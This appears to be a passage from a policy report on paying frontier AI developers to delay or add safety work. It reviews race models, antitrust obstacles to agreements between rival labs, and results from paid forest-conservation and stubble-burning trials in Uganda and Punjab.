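The payer in these examples lowers a price. A cash gift would change nothing in the same model, because each developer already buys all the computing it finds worthwhile, and the gift adds the same amount to its payoff whatever it does. Cash matters when developers are short of resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows them down.

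Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe when it arrives depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources lower the risk. Above that number, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, and extra resources raise the risk. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that such a firm races because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The critical number is where the expected value of AGI to a firm falls to zero, so a payer would have to know what developers expect from AGI as well as how many of them there are.

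A developer paid to delay can also spend the money on a larger training run afterwards, and may be able to borrow against it before then. A contract that bans spending the payment on chips does not solve this because money is fungible. The developer can use the payment for salaries and buy chips with the money it would have spent on salaries.

Money restricted to safety has the same problem. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on performance and $100 million on safety, and a foundation gives it $60 million for safety alone. The developer can spend the grant as promised, cut its own safety budget to $40 million and move the difference to performance. Safety spending stays at $100 million and performance spending rises to $960 million. A grant of $150 million would raise safety spending to $150 million, but the developer could then move its own $100 million safety budget to performance.

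*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety and that subsidies tied to what developers do are probably much better. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager went on to compare three such tools, which *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarizes:

- Developers get a discount on computing and other inputs that they use for safety research.
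- Developers get a subsidy on all their spending if an auditor certifies that their plans meet a set level of safety.
- Developers pay a penalty if they fail the audit and receive nothing if they pass.

The audited subsidy, the penalty and the discount all do more for safety than cheap computing that developers can use as they wish. The audited subsidy and the penalty can be much more effective than the discount, both in cost and in the safety they achieve. This is probably partly because money is fungible. A discount is harder to divert than a grant, because the developer gets it only on safety work it does, but it still saves the developer money on work it would have done anyway. Auditing the final level of safety makes it less important which budget paid for what.

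With the audit, nobody has to choose the right developer to subsidize either. The auditor assesses how safe a developer will be once it has the subsidy, so a company that was careful before can't relax afterwards. Any developer can qualify, so no rival has to race against a competitor chosen for its good reputation.

In the two-developer example, cutting corners gains a developer at most $340 million. Paying $350 million to each developer that passes a reliable audit would keep both careful, at a cost of $700 million. A $350 million fine for failing would have the same effect at no cost beyond the audit. Each developer would earn $3.10 billion instead of $2.23 billion, so both would have reason to support the fine. Jensen makes this point about races in general and says developers may even prefer a harsher penalty if it is needed to stop their competitors from cutting corners. A fine can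 stop them only if it applies to every serious competitor.

### Rewards, fines and who bears the cost

Developers in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) copy whichever strategy is doing well, whereas Jensen's work out their best choice. The model has 100 developers, who race in pairs for an average of 100 rounds. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which costs it money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

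If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any encouragement. Below 33%, the group does better when everyone takes the risk, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. Between these figures, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe developers win more often and the others copy them. The group needs an incentive only in this middle range.

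The incentives in this model come from other developers, who can slow down an unsafe opponent or help a safe one go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the middle range, punishment reduces unsafe behavior even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. Rewards work only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses, and they beat punishment only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the receiver gains much more. In one such case, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because those that accept help and give none do better.

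When the risk is below 33%, very efficient punishment discourages risk-taking that would have left the group better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect, so the researchers recommend them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

Rewards in this model are extra speed, so they can make a race both safer and shorter. That suits a payer who wants AI to arrive soon and safely, but not one who is paying to delay it. The recommendation also depends on disasters harming only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, the group would gain from recklessness in fewer cases, and over-regulation would be a smaller worry.

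Tsoy models one AI provider and several firms that use its system, and shows that safety spending by one company can displace safety spending by another. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they cut it back by exactly as much as the provider's extra training helps them. Total safety doesn't change, so a subsidy to the provider achieves nothing unless it is large enough to replace the firms' work entirely. In that case, the government should subsidize the firms instead. Once the provider does so much safety training that the firms do none, only a subsidy to the provider raises safety.

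The public pays for a subsidy, while the industry pays for audits and fines, though the cost does not always fall on the provider. If auditors hold the firms to a minimum standard, the firms pay for the extra training and may stop using the system. The firms also pay the fines for accidents, but they will then pay less for access, so the provider bears part of the cost. The firms in Tsoy's model compete for customers rather than race to build something first, so these results may not hold in a race.

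### How much rivals slow down when one developer does

If the payer in the two-developer example can reach only one of them, a payment of $350 million keeps that developer careful while the other goes on cutting corners. The chance of a disaster falls from 28% to 23.5%, about half the improvement from paying both. The unpaid rival does best of all, because its expected payoff rises from $2.23 billion to $3.42 billion. The leakage here is the rival's better chance at the prize, which would also help it attract staff and investors.

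In that example the rival can only be careful or cut corners. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets rivals adjust their speed and estimates how far they would. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three frontier developers, each of which chooses what share of its computing to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A developer's payoff is:

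U = (chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πw + B)

The middle factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r of 0.25% over the T months the developer takes to reach its goal. B is the value of its business if the world avoids a catastrophe, Π is the prize for commercial leadership and w is the chance of winning it. That chance depends on how early the developer reaches its goal compared with its rivals. Each developer accounts for a third of the total danger. Going slower usually reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability.

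Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of a catastrophe on the way is 75%. Gan assumes the prize is half of the industry's final value. He then sets how much arriving early matters so that the three developers choose to spend 50% of their computing on research. With that setting, a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

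The table shows what happens when one developer restrains itself, compared with a common rule that holds all three to the same share.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk if one slows | Catastrophe risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

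The last row shows the share that the developers would choose if they had to pick one for everyone, and it would stretch the 18 months to 69. A developer that adopts it alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. Most of that comes from its own restraint. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have been about 61% under the model's formula, so their slowing accounts for about 4 points of the 18-point reduction. If they had sped up to the model's limit of 95%, the risk would still have fallen, to about 68%. That is reassuring for a payer worried about leakage, but it depends on the assumption that a developer that stops removes a third of the danger.

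The same formula gives a rough price for restraining one developer. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, but its chance of surviving to keep its business rises from 25% to 43%. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, so a payment of that size would cover the loss. This figure holds only for a developer that believes the risk is 75%, and one that thinks the danger is small would ask for much more. Each unpaid rival's expected value more than doubles.

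When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down, because they are now more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. They may also speed up, because an extra month's lead may improve their chances by more than before. Gan shows that when the restraint is small, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is less. The multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five, so paying one developer to hold back is more likely to make rivals speed up in a crowded field. Gan's example, with three developers and a prize three times the value of the business, is exactly at the threshold.

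Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A contract with heavy penalties might serve as that commitment, but rivals would need to see that the developer was keeping it.

One developer's restraint achieves so little because the others can still compete for the prize. Gan divides the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule into two causes. Developers compete for the prize, and each counts only its own third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If developers are first made to count all of the danger they create, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three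 times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

Paying for safety work does not stop developers from racing, and part of the benefit is lost because they race faster. In the model, if every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also increase research from 50% to 75% of their computing, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4%. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

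Gan's model also gives reason to doubt that developers should be paid to keep capability research secret. In the model, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every developer. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule, whereas secrecy keeps them racing. However, the catastrophe in the model comes from AI that escapes human control, so the argument does not cover findings that would help criminals or hostile governments. Gan also notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them.

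### Assumptions that nobody has tested

None of these economists fitted a model to the behavior of actual AI developers. Gan presents his numbers as an illustration, and the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan assumed that developers use half of their computing for research and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't show that the contest is that strong. The method fails if the 18 months shrink to fewer than about 13. It also fails when the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because developers would then use more than half of their computing for research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes a full-speed race.

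Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations in general, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and reported the patterns that held in every case they tried. In their model, developers know exactly what the others believe, and all choose once, at the same time. In Gan's model, each developer also picks one research share and keeps it throughout. A contract for a six-month delay would play out differently, because rivals could wait to see whether the developer complied and a new company could enter the race in the meantime.

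Both models leave out what developers earn from customers along the way. That makes them a poor guide to paying a developer not to release a finished AI model, where the most direct leakage is that customers buy from a rival instead. The rival can spend the extra revenue on chips.

Leakage could also happen through the price of computing, which every model here treats as independent of what the paid developer buys. If a large developer stopped buying chips for a year, its competitors might get them sooner and more cheaply. Jensen's result for identical developers implies that cheaper computing would make the remaining developers less safe whenever the safety-performance tradeoff is strong. The size of this effect depends on how scarce chips are. A payer could limit it by having the developer keep its chips and use them for other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

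Testing Gan's prediction would require a case in which one developer slowed down, along with records of how its rivals divided their computing power before and after. Companies rarely publish such records, but a payer could require access to them in its contracts.

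## Developers paying one another to hold back

Developers could also pay each other to hold back. If one company's speed endangers the rest, they have a reason to pay it to slow down, and no government or foundation needs to fund the deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that whoever suffers a harm can bargain with whoever causes it, and that if the harm costs one side more than it earns the other, some payment leaves both better off. The argument works best when there are only two parties and they can bargain at little cost and enforce the agreement. Frontier AI has more than two developers, and most of the people at risk don't work for any of them.

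### Why several developers bargain badly

Suppose a developer could earn $400 million from a risky capability that would cost each of its three rivals $250 million in expected losses, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry. If each rival pays the developer $150 million to withhold it, the developer makes $50 million more than the capability would have earned, and each rival is $100 million better off.

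But each rival would do even better by refusing to pay. The other two could split the $450 million and each still come out $25 million ahead, while the one that refused would avoid its full $250 million loss without paying anything. If two refuse, the deal collapses, since the third won't spend $400 million to avoid losing $250 million.

Rivals paying a developer to withhold a capability would consider only their own losses. If releasing it would cost three rivals $100 million each and the public $5 billion, the rivals would offer at most $300 million in total, and a developer that expected to earn more than that would release it.

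Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyze a similar problem, in which companies replace workers with AI and the laid-off workers then buy less from every company. A group of companies that agrees to automate less still ignores the damage its automation does to companies outside the group. In an industry of five companies, an agreement among three cuts its members' excess automation in half, and only an agreement among all five removes it. Members also gain by cheating, and punishment comes too late because companies can't see one another's internal decisions and automation is hard to undo.

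Some of this applies to frontier AI. There are few leading developers, which makes an agreement that includes all of them easier to imagine, but each company's research is at least as hard for the others to see, and nobody can take back the knowledge of how to build a model.

### Keeping a safe pace without payment

Developers need to pay each other only if they won't slow down for free. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would do so. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from zero to full, and can respond to what the other has done. Safety research advances by itself at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with safety. Once it moves ahead, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a rate h. Until then, each firm earns:

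profit = e^(αA − βB)

A is the firm's own capability and B is its rival's. The firm gains from its own progress at rate α and loses from its rival's at the smaller rate β.

What happens depends on how the danger h compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each firm's future is worth, as a multiple of its starting profit, if both keep pace with safety or both race. It assumes the danger is constant once a firm is ahead of safety.

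| Danger (h) | Both keep pace | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | They race |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Either is possible |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | They can keep pace, and all-out racing is no longer stable |

At a danger of 0.3, both firms prefer the race, so neither has a reason to pay the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing maximizes their combined profit. In that case, payments between them can't help, and only someone who bears the public's losses would want to fund a slowdown.

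At 0.9, both firms would be better off if both kept pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. They can avoid racing without paying each other if each keeps pace for as long as the other does and races forever after a breach. At 1.5, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a danger of 0.3 would be enough to end the all-out race. This is more encouraging than Gan's model, in which developers respond to extra safety work by racing faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no risk if they only keep pace with safety research, and they give up less profit by doing so when that research speeds up.

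Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, the firm can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it builds. At a danger of 0.9, keeping pace is worth 0.40, while cheating is worth 0.34 if rivals notice at once and approaches 0.42 if they notice very late. Firms can therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models, provided the evaluators can see enough.

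The model has only two firms, and neither can affect how fast safety research advances. Each firm also counts only its own lost profits. If the firms cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to slow down.

### Promising away the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that it could also make a race between AI developers safer, because a company with less to gain from winning has less reason to neglect safety.

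They start from the *Racing to the Precipice* model, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses how much of its speed to give up for safety. The fastest company wins, and its level of safety is the chance that no disaster follows. When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough care to stay ahead:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

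Enmity measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing is half as bad. A leader that is 0.25 ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

If the companies pledge the whole prize to good causes, winning and losing are worth the same, and nobody gains by taking risks. How much a company loses by pledging depends on how much it values the donations. In the paper's main example, two companies have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23%, and each company's expected payoff is 0.58, where 1 is the payoff from winning safely and keeping the whole prize. With a full pledge there is no disaster, so a company should sign if a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to it. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With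 five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45%, and a company should sign if a donated dollar is worth at least 33 cents to it.

Bova and colleagues deal with free-riding by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A company can't refuse and still benefit from the others' promises, because its refusal cancels them. But this lets any company veto the clause, including one that enters the race later.

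Companies also have to stay in once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that they would rarely want to leave, but their formulas give a less reassuring result in the two-company example. Suppose both companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents and sign a full pledge before the race. Once they learn their positions, the leader prefers the pledge to having no clause only if it would otherwise run at least a 40% risk of disaster. The race is that close only about 28% of the time. In 56% of cases, the leader is so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway, so leaving would cost the good causes money without making anyone less safe. In the other 16%, some of the danger would return if it left.

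A smaller pledge could keep the leader in the agreement. If the leader faced a 20% risk without a clause, pledging 29% of the prize would be enough to remove the risk, and its payoff would rise from 0.80 to 0.88. A clause that lets the companies renegotiate the share should therefore last longer than a fixed promise to give everything away. Enforcement may be the bigger problem, because a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to defy the courts.

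### Paying in technology

A leader could also offer a laggard technology in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing to build transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough.

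Under the deal, the trailing developer stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on the size of the gap between them. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. When they are worth more, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it is, and a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the states can agree when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

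High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In this example, if losing the race reduces a state's payoff by one unit per period instead of four, the leader won't share whatever the gap, because it has less to lose from a race.

Offering a laggard cash to stop its research can fail in cases where offering technology works, and the reverse is also true. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard sees this coming, it will start racing again before the payments stop, and a leader that expects this won't begin paying. The problem is worst when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. A single large payment also fails between states, because the laggard can take it and continue its research. Two companies in the same country could ask a court to enforce their contract, but only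 if the contract is legal.

The deal reduces accidents and takes one competitor out of the race, but the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough, so the deal is a poor way to delay it. The technology may also help the laggard later. Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some studies they cite find that states receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

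### A broker that taxes cooperation

Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a broker that finds developers with something useful to share, such as computing power, data or design ideas, and arranges the deal. Sharing speeds up both developers, which leaves less time for safety research. The broker charges the developers a fee equal to that harm and spends it on alignment research. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

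Suppose the chance that a system is safe to deploy rises with the years of safety research, reaching 39% after five years. A deal that brings deployment a month closer then raises the chance of disaster by about half a percentage point. If a disaster would cost $5 billion, the broker's fee should be about $25 million. Developers will pay it if it is less than both the gain from sharing and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. But if a disaster would cost $5 trillion, the fee should be about $25 billion, and many developers would rather negotiate directly. Kapelko expects that developers won't go around the broker because they could be excluded from future deals, but this threat works only if those deals are worth more than the fees.

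The scheme backfires if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable. Above a critical share, the fund can't make AI safe before the leading developer is ready to deploy, however many deals the broker arranges. That share is smaller when deployment is close or when much safety work remains. In Kapelko's more exact version of the model, arranging more deals can do harm even below that share. Arranging four times as many deals roughly halves the time the fund needs, but it can eventually cut the time to deployment to a quarter if any of the research also advances capabilities.

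Kapelko proposes funding only projects that measurably do little to advance capabilities. Researchers still disagree about how to measure this, even for work such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The broker doesn't pay anyone to hold back, so a developer that takes part may move faster than it would have alone.

### When paying a rival is illegal

All these arrangements involve agreements between competitors, which are suspect under antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

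The closest precedents are pay-for-delay deals between drug companies. Suppose a brand-name drug earns its maker $100 million a year, but once a cheaper generic arrives, the brand will earn $40 million and the generic $20 million. If the brand's maker pays the generic company $35 million a year to stay away, both companies make more money, while patients and insurers keep paying the higher price. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that such a deal was illegal per se. The maker of the heart drug Cardizem CD had agreed to pay a generic competitor $40 million a year to keep its version off the market.

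The Supreme Court took a more cautious view in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and held a patent that generic companies disputed. One of them, Actavis, agreed to stay off the market until 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for marketing services. The Court ruled that the patent did not shield the deal from antitrust law, but it declined to presume that such deals are illegal. Judges must instead apply the rule of reason, and a large payment with no good explanation suggests that the patent holder is paying to avoid competition.

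An AI developer that paid a rival not to release a model would be in a weaker legal position than Solvay, because it would usually have no patent to support a claim to keep the rival's model off the market. It would also gain the rival's customers, so the payment could be profitable even if the model was harmless, and a judge could not tell from the payment whether safety was the real motive. Even a sincere motive might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

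European law poses a similar risk. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, notes that the EU fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on technology they already had for making cars cleaner than emissions rules required.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sorts types of safety cooperation by their legal risk under US law. He draws partly on a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for developers to pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

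| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A developer pauses by its own choice | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers contract with each other to pause | High, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor says so | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires developers to pause | None |
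| Developers test each other's models or share incident reports | Low, and probably lawful if challenged |
| Developers share release dates or pricing plans | High, because it helps them avoid competing |

Felstead doesn't discuss payments between rivals, but his categories suggest where they would fall. Buying a rival's incident reports would be close to the safe end, as long as the reports left out commercial plans, while paying the rival to delay a model would be at the other end. Routing the money through a foundation might not help if the developers had agreed among themselves what it would buy, since the foundation would then be in much the same position as the shared auditor. A government that pays one developer from public funds has the legal advantage of an outside payer, because it is not making an agreement between competitors.

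Felstead suggests several reforms:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he proposes an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
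- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines with a safe harbor for AI safety work.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance. The department's answer states only its present intentions, and it may decline to give one.

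Agency guidance also does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026. Restoring the old safe harbors would do little for frontier developers, because one covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market and another required at least three independent research efforts that could compete with the group's own.

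In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss jointly limiting their pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Six days later, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written by ChatGPT, suggests that the plaintiff will have most trouble showing that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

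Officials have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that established companies could use safety to keep out competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. That guidance could follow a 2014 policy statement on sharing technical information about cyber threats, but that statement is of little help to companies that want to agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

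## What happened when people, firms and states were paid to hold back

Nobody has tried these contracts with an AI developer, but governments and charities have paid landowners not to cut down trees, factories not to release a greenhouse gas and a state not to build nuclear weapons. The best evidence comes from randomized trials, in which researchers choose by lottery who gets an offer. Comparing them with the group that got no offer shows what they would have done without payment, which a payer normally can't observe.

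### Ugandan forest owners

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a program in western Uganda, run from 2011 to 2013, in which a local conservation trust paid landowners to keep their forest. A lottery picked 60 of 121 villages to take part. Owners there could earn 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing, paid in cash at the end of the year. They had to enroll all of their primary forest, and the trust's monitors made spot checks for recent clearing. An owner who broke the contract lost the payment but paid no fine.

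The average owner had about two hectares, so could earn $56 a year from the payment. Owners had been making an average of $44 a year from timber products, so the payment roughly matched what they gave up, though some would have lost much more than others.

Of the 564 owners studied in the villages offered payment, 32% signed up, and 88% of those kept their forest. The researchers compared whole villages, using satellite images sharp enough to detect the loss of single trees. After about a year and a half, villages with the offer had lost 4.2% of their tree cover, compared with 9.1% in the others.

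Owners who were likely to cut their trees signed up for the program about as often as the rest. Jayachandran and colleagues calculate that if only the third of owners least likely to cut had signed up, the program would have had no effect, because all the money would have gone to people who were keeping their trees anyway. The actual result may have been partly luck. About three quarters of those who stayed out had not heard of the program, did not understand it or missed the sign-up day, so enrollment had little to do with owners' plans. A frontier developer would read the offer closely and know its own plans, so a payer should expect much more of the money to go to developers that would have complied anyway.

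The trial also found no leakage. It used images of whole villages, which would have shown owners sparing enrolled forest but cutting trees next door. The researchers looked for extra cutting near government forest reserves, and in villages without the offer that were close to villages with it, and found none. Timber dealers did not visit the villages without the offer more often. The trial could not show whether dealers bought more timber elsewhere in Uganda, and the researchers expect such effects to matter in a larger program. The absence of leakage in Uganda is weak evidence about AI, because the 60 villages supplied a tiny part of a national market, while a frontier developer supplies a large part of its own.

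Owners who were offered a contract were 17 percentage points less likely to let others gather firewood in their forest, which probably hurt poorer neighbors who had no part in the contract.

#### After the payments stopped

Three years after the last payment, a team that included several of the original researchers bought new satellite images. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) gives the results:

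| Tree cover lost | Villages with the offer | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| During the program | 2.8% a year | 6.0% a year |
| After payments ended | 7.4% a year | 8.3% a year |
| Whole period, 2011 to 2016 | 37.4% | 46.6% |

Owners went back to cutting as soon as the money stopped, but they did not cut faster to make up for lost time, so the gap between the two groups remained. It seems to have widened, although the World Bank team could not rule out that it stayed the same. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* reported similar results from a comparison of 268 people, some of whom had received money from the program. Four years after the program ended, former recipients were clearing forest at much the same rate as everyone else, but they still had the trees they had saved earlier.

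Whether the program was worth its cost depends mostly on how quickly owners caught up on the cutting they had postponed. Delaying a ton of carbon dioxide emissions cost $0.46, made up of $0.20 in payments and $0.26 in monitoring and administration. Before the follow-up, Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that the benefits would be only 0.8 times the costs if owners caught up at once, 2.4 times if they caught up over four years, and 14.8 times if they simply returned to their normal pace. Owners' behavior in the follow-up was closest to the last case.

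An AI developer is more likely to catch up than a forest owner, because it comes out of a delay with better algorithms and newer chips, while an owner who stops cutting for two years does not get faster at cutting. Most of a six-month delay could therefore disappear within months of the contract's end. The Ugandan program would have lost money if owners had caught up that quickly.

Payments might also weaken people's own reasons for holding back, so that they behave worse afterwards than if nobody had paid them. Economists call this crowding out. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer, Engel and de Laat, 2023) found no sign of it in long-term experimental evidence from Uganda. The World Bank team also found no clear difference in long-run response between owners who had thought deforestation harmful before the program and other owners.

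### Farmers in Punjab

In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers burn the stalks left after the rice harvest so that they can sow wheat in time, and the smoke drifts to Delhi. A 2015 court ruling banned the practice, but the authorities rarely enforce the ban. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Money (Not) to Burn*, tested whether payment would work better. In 2019 they divided 171 villages, with 1,668 farmers, into three groups:

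- Farmers in 51 villages received no offer.
- Farmers in 58 villages could earn 800 rupees (about $10) or 1,600 rupees an acre after an inspector confirmed that they had not burned any field.
- Farmers in 62 villages could earn a total of 800 rupees an acre, but received a quarter or a half of it at the start and kept that part whatever they did.

Inspectors had only a few days to check a field, after the farmer cleared it and before he plowed it, because plowing hides the signs of a fire. The researchers therefore made each farmer responsible for calling the inspectors, who then walked the fields looking for ash and scorched roots. The contract covered all of a farmer's rice land, so he could not comply by sparing one field and burning another. To measure burning among farmers who never called, the researchers trained a computer model on satellite images. The model classified fields correctly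 82% of the time.

About 72% of farmers in both groups that were offered a contract signed it. Signing cost nothing, since the only penalty for burning was losing the payment, and most of those who signed burned their fields anyway. Only 8.5% of farmers offered the ordinary contract complied, compared with 18% of those offered part of the money in advance.

The ordinary contract looks worse in the satellite data. Farmers offered it burned as often as farmers offered nothing, so the payments all went to people who would not have burned anyway, even though the researchers had chosen farmers whose equipment suggested that they usually burned. Among farmers with the advance, burning was about 8 percentage points lower than in the group without an offer. The satellite evidence that the advance beat the ordinary contract is a little weaker. If the two worked equally well, a gap that large would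 appear by chance about 7% of the time.

The 800-rupee payment was probably too small. Renting a baler, the cheapest alternative to burning, cost about 1,000 rupees an acre, and the methods the government subsidized cost about 3,000. According to J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, the state government helped choose the rate because it could afford to pay it across Punjab.

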